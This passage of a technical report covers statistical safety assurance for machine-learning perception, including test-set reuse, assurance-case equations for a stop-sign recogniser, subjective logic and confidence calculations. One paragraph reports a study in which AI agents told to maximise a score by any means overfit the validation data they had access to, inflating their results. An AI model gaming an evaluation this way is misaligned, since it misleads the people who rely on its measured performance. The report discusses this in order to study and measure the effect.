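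### Choosing among models on one test set

Developers can weaken a test set without training on it, by using its results to decide which model to keep. If they test k models that all just exceed the permitted failure rate, each has a probability of at most α of passing by luck. The probability that at least one passes is therefore at most kα. This is called a union bound, and it holds even if the models make similar mistakes. To keep the overall risk at α, the developer tests each model at the stricter level α/k. For a test without misses, the number of images becomes:

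n ≈ ln(k/α) / q

Here q is the failure rate in the claim. Because k appears inside a logarithm, the correction is cheap:

| Models compared | Images needed without a miss | Most misses in 100,000 by the exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,601 | 149 |
| 10 | 5,751 | 142 |
| 50 | 6,555 | 137 |
| 1,000 | 8,051 | 130 |

The developer must fix the k models before seeing any test results. If each result influences the design of the next model, the number of models that could have arisen grows very quickly. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the resulting guarantee as exponentially worse in k.

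Restricting what developers learn from the test set reduces the harm from reusing it. If they hear only "fail" and stop at the first pass, there is one possible sequence of up to k models, and the table still applies. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studies a looser rule that reveals only whether each model beats the best so far. With 50 submissions, about 14 million histories could lead to a seventh improvement. Counting them all raises the number of clean images needed for the stop-sign claim to about 13,000, less than three times the original number. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) likewise divides the permitted error among all possible histories and uses exact binomial tests.

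The simplest protection is a locked test set that the developer uses once, after making every choice on other data. If the model fails and the developer changes it in response, the next claim needs a new test set or a correction for reuse planned in advance.

The union bound doesn't help when test data has leaked into training, because it would have to cover the enormous number of models that training can produce. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained models directly on their test images as a check, and every model reached 100% accuracy on those images.

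### How much harm does reuse do?

A small test set can overstate a model's accuracy if the developer also used it to choose the model. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a developer chooses among 50 candidates using a set of 200 cases and measures 92.0% accuracy on the same set. When the developer chooses using other data, accuracy on an untouched set of 200 cases is 86.0%.

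Reusing test sets has harmed large public benchmarks less than many researchers feared. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a study of about a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of substantial harm on fresh test data from the same source. One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that models trained for the same task make similar predictions, so testing many of them gives fewer chances for a lucky result. Having many possible answers also seems to reduce the harm, but a stop-sign recogniser has only two.

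In October 2026, Fregonara and colleagues tested the effect of choosing a configuration by its test results, using 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they compared 30 configurations and chose one by its validation results and one by its test results. On the two image benchmarks, both methods gave the same test accuracy in 41% and 48% of runs, nearly always because they chose the same configuration. On average, the gain from choosing on the test set was about half the normal variation between runs. The ranking of model types barely changed, so the researchers consider the practice relatively harmless when everyone does it.

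That is reassuring for comparing models, but a failure-rate claim depends on the actual number. If accuracy normally varies by half a percentage point between runs, a gain of half that is 0.0025, more than the entire stop-sign target. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* also notes that repeated evaluation may still pick the right model but give an unreliable estimate of its performance.

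The reassuring results also come from developers who were not trying to exploit the test set. Bertran and colleagues studied AI agents that develop models on their own. Under normal conditions, a new agent could largely reproduce another agent's results from a 32-token summary of its method, which suggests that the method contained few details of the validation data. The researchers also gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, these agents' validation result was more than 10% better than their result on unseen data.

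## How can an assurance case put numbers on data-quality gaps?

A real test set usually has several defects, such as wrong labels, too few night scenes and many frames from the same drives. An assurance case has to account for all of them together. Under most published guidance, developers should describe each gap and explain why it is acceptable. Kläs and colleagues propose instead to estimate how many failures each gap could hide, and to deduct that number from the safety target.

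### Gaps explained in words

AMLAS is a widely used six-stage process from the University of York for building safety cases for learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) tells developers to write requirements for four properties of their data: relevance to the intended use, completeness across the expected conditions, accuracy (including that of the labels) and balance between different kinds of sample. They then check the data against these requirements and must justify any discrepancy in writing.

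The guidance gives an example with 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, which make 16,856 combinations. A check might reveal that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The developer should then explain why this gap doesn't matter. The explanation may be reasonable, but the claimed failure rate stays the same whether or not the explanation is right.

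*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies AMLAS to a stop-sign detector for British roads. The example's images were taken in Germany with a different camera, and too few show heavy rain. The developer argues that the two cameras have the same resolution and comparable performance, removes images of signs that British roads don't have, and adds synthetic rain. These steps are sensible, but a failure-rate claim of 0.002 also needs an estimate of how many more signs the detector misses with the new camera.

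The final test set also over-represents difficult cases on purpose, so the developer would have to re-weight the results before using them in a failure-rate claim.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for an emergency brake that recognises pedestrians in a simulator. The brake's developers set a target miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres, but wrote the data requirements in words. The only data requirement they link directly to the miss rate is that the images show all types of pedestrian in the ODD. They reserved three of their eight simulated figures (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) for the final test. Each appears in 616 scenarios, so the test has 1,848 scenarios but only three different pedestrians. If a pedestrian's appearance largely decides whether the detector fails, the effective sample size is closer to three than to 1,848.

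Other guidance is no more specific. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* sets an objective of "sufficiently representative" data but gives no measure of sufficiency. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) presents a safety argument for a parking system that likewise treats correct labels, representativeness and coverage as claims to verify rather than as quantities.

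Written justifications are still useful because looking for gaps often leads to repairs, as with the synthetic rain. They are also the only option for gaps that nobody can measure. But a reviewer who reads five reasonable explanations cannot tell whether the five gaps together could exceed the target.

### Doing enough and meeting a target

The poster *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) divides the claim that a component is safe enough into two branches. In the first, the developer argues that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that further safety measures would cost too much for the benefit they bring. In the second, the developer argues that the failure probability is below a fixed target.

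Neither branch is enough on its own. A developer may do everything practicable and still produce a recogniser that misses too many signs. A developer may also meet a target that is too easy. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning that helps an operator avoid a low-risk mistake. Even a warning that often fails to appear is better than none, so the target could be lax, but the developer should still remove faults that are easy to fix.

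The branches also need different evidence. Careful design and analysis during development can remove faults, which supports the ALARP branch, but they do not show how often the remaining faults will cause failures. For the numerical branch, the developer needs evidence from specification, testing and operation. Correcting wrong labels likewise supports the ALARP branch, while the numerical branch requires an estimate of how many remain.

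The target comes from the safety required of the whole vehicle. Engineers may take that safety level from existing standards or derive it from a requirement that automated vehicles cause less harm than human drivers. They then work out how much of the permitted risk to assign to the recogniser.

### Building the equation

The developer uses the test to calculate q, an upper limit on the miss rate at 99.99% confidence. With perfect data and no use outside the ODD, the stop-sign claim holds if q is at most 0.002.

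In practice, some cars will leave the ODD. They may cross the border into France, or Germany may change the design of its stop signs. If a share o of encounters falls outside the ODD and the recogniser fails in all of them, the condition becomes:

q(1 − o) + o ≤ 0.002

Kläs and colleagues set o at 0.0005, which lowers the permitted q to 0.0015. In a test of 100,000 images, the exact binomial bound then allows 106 misses instead of 149.

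There are infinitely many possible inputs outside the ODD, and nobody can draw a representative sample of them, so no test can justify assuming anything less than certain failure across all of them. This assumption seems harsh, since a recogniser trained in Germany would probably find many French stop signs. A developer who expects regular trips to France can extend the ODD to French roads and test the recogniser there.

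The share o also grows over time as signs and streets change. If the test gives a q of 0.0012, the claim holds only until o reaches 0.0008. After that, the developer needs new tests on current streets.

A monitor in the vehicle can win back some of this margin by warning the vehicle when the recogniser's answer is doubtful. The vehicle can then slow down, switch to a simpler algorithm or ask the driver to take over. If the monitor detects a share d of the misses, the condition is:

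q(1 − o − d) + o ≤ 0.002

In the example, the monitor detects 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but the lower limit on that share at 99.99% confidence is only about 30%. With d = 0.30, the permitted q rises to 0.0021.

The vehicle can also check its position by GPS. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of the encounters outside the ODD happen outside Germany and that the GPS check detects 99% of these. The detected share g is then 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the permitted q rises to 0.0025.

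The last term is the label-fault rate h. Since hidden failures cannot be more common than wrong labels, q + h takes the place of q, which gives the complete equation:

(q + h)(1 − o − d) + o(1 − g) ≤ 0.002

If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the permitted q falls by 0.001 in every case:

| What the calculation includes | Permitted q with correct labels | Permitted q with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
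| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the ODD | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| The same, plus detection of misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| The same, plus the GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Without runtime detection, the two deductions reduce the number of allowed misses to only 25 in 100,000 images. Adding both forms of detection raises it to about 106. So the equation can help a developer as well as hinder one, because it includes the benefit of safety measures that a test of the recogniser alone would leave out.

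### Why learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs get no credit

Many developers add a second learned component that flags images unlike those the system has seen before. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such detectors but consider it questionable to give them numerical credit, for example by including their detection rate in g, as with the GPS check.

The developer has plenty of images from inside the ODD and can measure how often the detector raises a false alarm on them. Measuring how often it catches images from outside the ODD would require a representative sample of everything outside, which does not exist. The developer can compare detectors on collections of such images, but the result depends on which collections are chosen.

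The detector in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows why data-quality gaps are hard to quantify. It compresses each image, reconstructs it, and flags the image if the reconstruction is poor. The developers generated five simple shapes to represent unfamiliar objects and reserved cubes and pyramids for the final test. A high detection rate on cubes would be weak evidence that the detector would flag a deer or a fallen tree. The developers also switched the detector off for objects less than 10 metres away because its results at close range were highly unreliable.

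GPS is different because a car's position has a known relation to the border, and engineers can measure how often the receiver is wrong. The credit still depends on the assumption that half of the encounters outside the ODD happen abroad. If the true share is 20%, g falls to 0.198, and the permitted q with correct labels falls from 0.0025 to 0.0023.

### Checking the sum

The equation combines several limits, each of which may be wrong. Three of them come from samples: the limits on the miss rate, the monitor's detection rate and the label-fault rate. If each holds with 99.99% confidence, the union bound guarantees only 99.97% confidence that all three hold. To keep the overall risk at 1 in 10,000, the developer calculates each limit at a third of that risk. For the basic stop-sign claim, this raises the number of clean images needed only from 4,601 to 5,150.

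The share of use outside the ODD is harder to estimate. Kläs and colleagues suggest combining expert judgement with past vehicle locations, recorded images and the rate at which signs have changed. They acknowledge that statistics alone usually cannot supply the figure, and ask experts to set an upper limit pessimistic enough for the stated confidence. At 99.99% confidence, the limit should be too low in only one of 10,000 such judgements, and nobody has the records to check whether experts can do this. If their limit has a 5% chance of being too low, the guaranteed confidence for the whole claim is just under 95%, no matter how many images the developer tests.

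The result is also sensitive to this figure. If o is 0.001 instead of 0.0005, and 0.1% of labels are wrong, a developer without runtime detection can no longer allow any misses.

There is a further problem with the way the monitor and the label faults interact. The equation assumes that the monitor detects 30% of all misses, including those that wrong labels hide. But the developer measured the detection rate on misses that the test had counted. The hidden ones may be faded or half-covered signs that both the annotators and the recogniser overlooked, and the monitor may overlook them too. A safer version gives no detection credit for them:

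q(1 − o − d) + h(1 − o) + o(1 − g) ≤ 0.002

Kläs and colleagues give this version on their poster, but their paper calculates with the more generous one. With 0.1% wrong labels, the poster version lowers the permitted q from 0.0011 to 0.0007 with the monitor alone, and from 0.0015 to 0.0011 with both the monitor and the GPS check. In a test of 100,000 images with the monitor alone, this reduces the allowed misses from 76 to 41. Developers should use the safer poster version unless they have measured the monitor on signs that annotators overlooked.

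The detection credit has other weaknesses. The example recogniser, with 200 misses in 100,000 images, has an upper limit of about 0.0026 on its miss rate, so it would fail even the most generous condition in the table. A better recogniser would leave fewer misses on which to measure the monitor. If the monitor detected eight of 20 misses, the lower limit on d would be only 0.08. The developer could search for more misses, but they would have to resemble the ones that occur in use.

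The equation also has no penalty for false warnings, so a monitor that flagged every image would get full credit. In a real vehicle, constant warnings would make the function useless, and drivers might start to ignore them. The credit is justified only if the vehicle responds safely to each warning.

The equation subtracts the detected misses as if all use fell inside the ODD, but only a share 1 − o does. This error is harmless because correcting it changes the permitted q by less than 0.000001.

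### Adding other gaps without counting them twice

Kläs and colleagues work out the effect of label faults only, and leave biased and incomplete data for later work. The following extension is not theirs, and nobody has tried it on a real system. It adds terms for a wrong mix of conditions and for missing conditions, using limits from earlier sections. Leaving out runtime detection for simplicity, the limit on the pfd becomes:

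pfd ≤ q + h + D × r + m + o

The term D × r is the limit given earlier on the error from a wrong mix of conditions. D is the distance between the test and operational profiles, and r is the range of miss rates among the tested conditions. The share m covers encounters inside the ODD in conditions with no test images. Each of these encounters counts as a failure.

Suppose 20% of the images in a test set were taken at night, and a log of encounters supports a night share of 15% to 25%. D is then at most 0.05. If the miss rate at night is at most 0.004, including misses that wrong labels hide, r is at most 0.004 and the wrong mix can add at most 0.0002. Suppose also that the test set contains no signs in glare, which affects one encounter in 20,000, and that annotators overlooked 0.05% of the signs.

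| Source of possible failures | Deduction from the target |
|---|---|
| Use outside the ODD, after the GPS check | 0.00025 |
| Untested glare | 0.00005 |
| Uncertain share of night scenes | 0.00020 |
| Overlooked signs | 0.00050 |
| Left for q | 0.00100 |

Defects in the data and use outside the ODD use up half of the target, so the developer can allow about 64 misses in 100,000 independent images, compared with 149 if the data were perfect.

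To avoid counting a gap twice, the developer has to assign each kind of encounter to one place in the sum. Snow belongs in o if the ODD excludes it, and in m if the ODD includes it but the test set does not. The distance D should then compare only the conditions that appear in the test set, because including the missing snow in D would count it a second time.

Re-weighting the results to match real use corrects for the wrong mix, so D × r needs to cover only the remaining uncertainty about the shares. But the developer must apply the same weights to label faults as to misses. Suppose annotators overlook 0.05% of signs by day and 0.4% at night. In a test set that is 95% daytime, the average label-fault rate is 0.07%. For the delivery fleet, which meets 40% of its signs at night, it is 0.19%, almost the entire target.

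Correlation between images already makes q larger, so a separate deduction would count it twice. If the 100,000 images are equivalent to only 20,000 independent ones, the developer in the example can allow roughly 25 misses instead of 64.

If the test images are a random sample of the encounters the claim covers, the developer can leave out both m and D × r, because the confidence limit already allows for conditions missing from the sample by chance.

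With any other kind of test set, conditions that nobody has listed are the hardest to account for. The table deducts only for glare. As the Good–Turing limits showed, with a log of 10,000 encounters the share of unrecorded conditions could still be several times the whole target, so the calculation can work only with a much longer log or a test on random encounters. A developer who makes no deduction for unlisted conditions should say so in the assurance case, since that deduction may be larger than all the others together.

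### Separate records for each situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) developed a method that could support the part of the sum for the mix of conditions. They divide the ODD into situations, such as a rainy night with little wind, and record successes and failures separately for each. To calculate the overall result, they weight each situation by how often it is likely to occur. If the vehicle cannot determine whether it is raining, the method divides each new result between the possible situations according to their probabilities.

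They tried this on an object detector trained on BDD100K, a collection of driving images, and report detailed results for detecting people. The separate records revealed local weaknesses and situations with little data that a single failure rate for all situations would not show. A stop-sign developer could see from the same records which conditions belong in m.

Herd and colleagues estimate how common each situation is by combining separate estimates for rain, wind and time of day as if these were independent. If rain is more common at night, this method would badly underestimate the pfd of the earlier recogniser that often fails on rainy nights. They also express their results in subjective logic, which keeps uncertainty separate from belief, so an assessor would have to convert the results into a limit before adding them to this sum.

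Herd and colleagues observe that current industrial safety cases combine numerical arguments for selected components with qualitative reasoning for the rest, and they do not expect developers to quantify everything.

### From equation to working assurance case

The figures in such a sum change whenever someone corrects labels, adds images or retrains the model, so an assurance case kept as a document can quickly fall out of date. Jöckel and colleagues address this with pyAC, a framework that lets data scientists build parts of an assurance case in Python and Jupyter notebooks, which combine text with runnable code.

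In pyAC, each claim is a Python object that records its context, its assumptions and any smaller claims that support it. A claim with no smaller claims under it refers to a measure, such as finding wrong labels. A blueprint is a notebook with step-by-step instructions and code for applying that measure. A data scientist runs the blueprint on a real data set to produce the evidence, then adds a conclusion about how far the evidence supports the claim. The framework records which versions of the model and the data were used, so an outside assessor can repeat the calculation.

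The worked example, the search for wrong traffic-sign labels mentioned earlier, belongs to the ALARP branch, so it does not produce a number for the sum. A similar notebook could calculate the permitted number of misses from the latest label audit and immediately show if a new model no longer met the target. Jöckel and colleagues planned to connect pyAC to existing tools for assurance cases, including the one for AMLAS.

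An assessor can easily check the arithmetic by rerunning the notebook, but this does not test whether assumptions such as o = 0.0005 are correct.

AMLAS has a longer record of use. Paterson and colleagues list applications to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a wildfire alarm and an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. The cancer tool is already in clinical use, which revealed a hazard its designers had not foreseen. The tool could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. These cases would have counted as successes in a calculation based only on missed cancers.

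Kläs and colleagues planned to try their approach on several real applications, but no published case appears to show a developer using the full equation for a real product. The evidence that the equation is feasible therefore comes from the stop-sign example, where most inputs are assumed.

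## How should doubt about the data be expressed when it cannot be measured?

A developer may doubt that the test images resemble German traffic closely enough, but have no data to express this doubt as a number of missed signs. The combined safety equation then has no term for it. An assessor can still state how strong the doubt is and work out how it affects the claim.

### Why 1% doubt can outweigh a strict claim

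Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is no higher than y, and is not prepared to say anything more. Bishop and colleagues worked out how likely the function could then be to fail on the next demand. In the worst case, the pfd is exactly y if the assessor is right and 1 if the assessor is wrong, so the chance is:

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

The worst-case pfd can never be lower than the doubt x, however strict the claim. Suppose the stop-sign test shows that the pfd is below 0.002 if the images are representative, and the assessor is 99% sure that they are, so x is 0.01. The worst case is then 0.01 + 0.002 − 0.00002, or about 0.012, which is six times the target. If the test had supported a limit of 0.00001, the worst case would still be about 0.01. The Sizewell B discussions included the argument that high confidence in a strict figure makes a weaker one safe to claim.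 Because the worst case cannot fall below x, that argument rarely works without test results.

The formula makes the extreme assumption that a recogniser tested on the wrong mix of images would miss every sign. If the assessor can justify a ceiling z on the miss rate even in that case, z replaces the 1 in the formula. With 1% doubt, a ceiling of 0.05 and a test limit of 0.0015, the worst case is 0.99 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.001985, which just meets the target.

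The result is also an average over what the assessor thinks possible. With a 1% doubt about the test set, the whole fleet is most likely fine, but if the doubt is justified, every car has the same problem at once. This is different from each car missing one sign in 100, and a decision-maker may reasonably care about the difference, which the single figure does not show.

### What clean operation does to the worst case

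One success rules out a function that always fails. After n successes, the most worrying possibility is a function bad enough to matter but good enough to have got through n demands by luck. For small x and more than a few demands, the doubt then adds only about x/(2.7n) to y. Bishop and colleagues calculated exact values for a claimed limit of 0.0005:

| Demands without a failure | Worst case, 90% initial confidence | Worst case, 99% initial confidence |
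|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 30 | 0.0018 | 0.00062 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence therefore needs only 30 clean demands to bring the worst-case average chance of failure below 0.002. The same assessor needed 4,670 clean images in the earlier CBI example because the target there was stricter: 99.99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.002.

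The clean demands must themselves meet the usual conditions for test data, so they cannot be more images from the doubtful test set. Even a small random sample of real encounters helps. For example, if the test limit is 0.0015 and the doubt about the test set is 1%, fifty random encounters without a miss lower the worst case from about 0.0115 to 0.0016.

A miss among the 50 would undo this. The assessor has not ruled out that a good recogniser never misses. If that were true, the miss could only have come from a bad one, so the worst case rises to almost 1. Learned functions usually miss occasionally, so the assessor would have to justify a minimum miss rate before using this argument for one.

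The level of confidence to require is a separate decision. After Sizewell B, members of a British study group discussed a companion to the ALARP principle that would require developers to be "as confident as reasonably practicable". Bishop and colleagues reported in 2011 that nobody had taken up the suggestion.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability cannot distinguish balanced evidence from no evidence. Someone who has seen a component succeed in 500 of 1,000 trials and someone who has seen no trials might both put its chance of success at 50%. Subjective logic, a calculus developed by Audun Jøsang, keeps these cases apart. An opinion about a statement has three parts that add up to 1:

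- belief b, the weight of evidence that the statement is true
- disbelief d, the weight of evidence that it is false
- uncertainty u, the weight that the evidence leaves uncommitted

A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability the assessor would give without any evidence, often 0.5. The expected probability is b + a × u.

With r successes and s failures, the usual conversion is:

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

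The person who saw 1,000 trials has the opinion (0.499, 0.499, 0.002), and the person who saw none has (0, 0, 1). Each opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates. With a base rate of 0.5, its parameters are r + 1 and s + 1. The curve is flat when there have been no trials and narrow after many.

The two operations that matter most for data quality are discounting and cumulative fusion. Discounting weakens an opinion when its source is doubtful. It multiplies both belief and disbelief by t, the assessor's belief in the source, and adds the amount removed to uncertainty. Cumulative fusion combines independent evidence about the same statement. When the evidence consists of counts, this amounts to adding up the successes and failures.

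### Discounting a measured recall

Recall is the share of real signs that the recogniser finds, or 1 minus the miss rate. Suppose a test of 10,000 images has five misses, which just meets the stop-sign target, and the assessor's belief that the test set is sound is 0.98. Discounting treats evidence that the data are bad in the same way as a lack of evidence that they are good, so it makes no difference whether the remaining 0.02 is disbelief or uncertainty.

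| | Before discounting | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.9993 | 0.9793 |
| Disbelief | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0002 | 0.0202 |
| Equivalent number of test images | 10,000 | 97 |
| Probability that the miss rate is below 0.002, from the beta distribution | 99.99% | 16% |

Disbelief and uncertainty now add up to 1 − 0.98 × 0.9993, or 0.0207. This is x + y − xy again, with x = 0.02 and y = 0.0007. In subjective logic, the base rate determines how much of the uncertainty counts as misses. The expected miss rate is 0.0106, five times the target, with a base rate of 0.5, but only 0.0007 with a base rate of 0.99. Whether the function meets the target therefore depends mainly on the base rate, which does not come from the test.

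The 16% confidence in the last row of the table is also hard to accept. If the test set is 98% likely to be sound, and a sound test gives 99.99% confidence in the target, then ordinary probability gives at least 98% confidence. Discounting gives the wrong result because it blends two very different possibilities, a sound test and a worthless one, into a single curve. The assessor can avoid this by forming an opinion on whether the miss rate is below 0.002 and discounting that opinion instead. A belief of 0.9999 then falls to 0.98.

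### An experiment with construction signs

In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) applied discounting to a network trained on German traffic signs. They looked at construction-site signs, where a highway pilot has to hand control back to the driver. The network found 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, a recall of 98%. The corresponding opinion is (0.975, 0.021, 0.004), and its beta distribution gives a 95% range from 95.6% to 99.1%.

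They then reduced the recall to account for calibration, which measures how well the network's stated confidence matches its actual results. This lowered the bottom of the range to 94%. (They print an uncertainty of 0.0002 for the calibration, but their formula gives 2/482, or about 0.004.) The adjustment is debatable because the count of 470 already reflects any signs that the network missed through poor calibration.

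Finally, they discounted the result for the combinatorial coverage of the data. They assumed a range of values instead of measuring one:

| Assumed coverage | Lower end of the 95% range for recall |
|---|---|
| 99.9% or more | 94% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 70% |

The exercise shows that modest doubt about coverage can matter more than test size. But treating 90% coverage as a 0.9 belief in the test result has no statistical basis, because coverage does not measure how common the missing combinations are. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further work is needed to establish how well their distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty. Until then, a decision-maker can use the ranges to compare sources of doubt, but not as confidence limits on the miss rate.

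### Opinions for a whole argument

A full assurance case has many claims, and doubt about the data may enter in several places. In *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, Herd, Burton and Zacchi (2024) treated safety as a deduction from assumptions about the model, the data and the environment to guarantees about behaviour. Herd, Kelly and colleagues extended the idea to the entire tree of claims in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (May 2026). They attached an opinion to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence, and a calculation to every link.

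How the method combines opinions depends on the structure of the argument. If a claim needs all its subclaims to be true, the method multiplies the opinions about them. If any one of several safety measures would be enough, it uses the counterpart of a logical "or". If several sources support the same claim, it fuses their opinions. Each link between a claim and the evidence below it also needs two further opinions, one about the claim if the evidence holds and one if it does not. A developer could use the first to record doubt about whether a good test result supports a claim about German roads.

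In their example, every link has a belief of 0.95 if the evidence holds and full disbelief if it does not. The three pieces of evidence have beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the opinion at the top has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. With perfect evidence, belief rises only to 0.86 and disbelief falls to 0. The remaining uncertainty of 0.14 comes entirely from the numbers that the assessors assigned to the links.

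Herd and colleagues acknowledge that multiplication and cumulative fusion require independent evidence, and that arguments often lack it because several measurements use the same data set or model. Suppose two measurements each give the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1). Fusing them raises belief to 0.947 and almost halves the uncertainty. But if both use the same images, and the only doubt is whether those images are representative, the second measurement does not reduce that doubt.

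Multiplication errs in the opposite direction when claims share a source of doubt. If two required claims are independent and each has a belief of 0.9, their joint belief is roughly 0.81. But if both depend on the same doubtful data set and on nothing else, they hold or fail together, and their joint belief should stay at 0.9. The method includes averaging fusion for dependent sources, but a systematic treatment of shared data remains future work. For now, it is safer to state the doubt about the data set once, as an assumption of the top claim, and leave it out of the branches.

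### Updating an opinion during operation

The other May 2026 paper, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026), deals with confidence that changes while a system is in use. It studies a traffic-cone detector in a driving simulator. In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues added uncertainty by hand to the subjective-logic opinion based on these results, to allow for doubts about the data.

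A monitor then checks the detector in windows of ten frames. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Windows without violations gradually raise belief in the performance claim. After a violation, the method immediately moves some belief to disbelief. This penalty is harsher than a Bayesian update because a violation may require quick action.

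In one simulated drive, the detector missed several cones, probably because they were partly hidden. Belief dropped at once and recovered slowly. In a short night drive, much of the uncertainty remained because there was little new evidence. A safety manager could respond to such changes by ordering a review or restricting the vehicle's use.

The result is a warning signal, though, not an estimate of the miss rate. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so confidence in the claim would keep growing. The method also assumes that the windows are independent, although neighbouring windows usually show the same cones. The monitor can identify missed cones only because the simulator supplies the right answers.

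### The case against confidence calculations

Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA. They reproduced the published examples where they could, changed them slightly, and checked whether the results still made sense. For nine of the 12 techniques, they found a case in which the results did not make sense.

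One of their examples uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a calculus related to subjective logic, to assess a safety argument covering 21 hazards. They added an operating history in which one hazard occurred far more often than permitted. The overall safety score fell only from 0.801 to 0.777 because the technique averaged this hazard with the 20 others.

They also found that a score can depend on how engineers divide up the hazards. When they merged 19 well-controlled hazards into one without changing the system, the published score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure appears to be a mistake, because the calculation still divides by 21 although only three hazards remain. Dividing by three gives the correct score of 0.555, which is still a large drop when only the grouping has changed.

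A third example resembles the problem of incomplete test data. When confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

One of the techniques with counterexamples is based on opinions and beta distributions, and fusing opinions can hide unfavourable evidence in the same way. Suppose the stop-sign test has five misses in 10,000 images, but the recogniser then misses 20 of 100 signs on real roads. Fusing the two results gives 25 misses in 10,100 signs, an apparent miss rate of 0.0025. The test set is probably unrepresentative, and developers should not average away the evidence of this. Multiplying opinions avoids this problem but turns many small doubts into a large one. Twenty independent claims with a belief of 0.98 each have a joint belief of only about 0.67.

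The other main objection is to the inputs, because elaborate arithmetic can make a guess look like a measurement. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for how strongly a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim. Burton and Herd (2023) likewise note in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that the numbers put into such calculations are uncertain and subjective.

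There was little evidence that the techniques work. In one experiment, 31 students rated the strength of simple arguments. When they repeated a rating, it changed by up to about one step on the scale. The technique's results differed from their ratings by about as much, but the researchers had tuned the technique on those same ratings. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but this was only their expectation. Graydon and Holloway call for studies of whether different people get similar results, whether equivalent arguments get similar scores, and whether low scores predict accidents.

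### Looking for reasons the claim might be false

The most developed answer comes from Assurance 2.0, a method for building assurance cases. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess a case from four perspectives: whether its logic is sound, whether it survives challenges, what risks remain, and how probable its claims are. Their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) explains how to calculate those probabilities, which is the last step in the assessment.

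Assessors first look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. A defeater for the stop-sign claim could be that most of the test images come from one town. The developer can answer it by adding test images from elsewhere or narrowing the ODD. The assessors may also accept it as a residual doubt, but only if they can show that the risk is negligible. They then check that each claim follows from the ones below it. A case with a serious unanswered defeater goes back to the developer without a score.

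This deals with the operating history in the NASA example, because the assessors would have to resolve that evidence before calculating anything. Bloomfield and Rushby think that calculi such as subjective logic run into trouble because they combine checking the logic, weighing objections and measuring strength in a single calculation.

Each step in the argument can also have a sideclaim, which states what must be true for the step to be valid, such as that the test images are representative. Confidence in the step is multiplied by confidence in its sideclaim. In the hazard list example, this gives 89.9% when the list is almost certainly complete and 76.5% when confidence in its completeness is 85%. If that confidence were 0.1%, the assessors would already have rejected the argument.

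The way to combine subclaims depends on how they are related. Confidence levels of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 can give very different results:

| Relation between the three subclaims | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All required, dependence unknown | At least 0.55 |
| All required, independent | 0.61 |
| Equally important separate parts of the problem | 0.85 |
| Checks of the same claim that fully overlap | 0.90 |
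| Independent checks of the same claim | 0.997 |

Tests that share a data set belong near the fourth row, even if they measure different things. Two independent checks with 95% and 90% confidence would together give 99.5% confidence, but if both use the same images, the safe figure to claim is 95%.

Under Assurance 2.0, assessors still cannot resolve a defeater that nobody has thought of, and conditions missing from the test data are often defeaters of this kind. The calculation for separate parts of a problem is still an average, so stronger claims can mask one that assessors accept with only modest confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the NASA critique mostly with worked examples, so the studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for are still needed.

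### Using uncertain numbers in a decision

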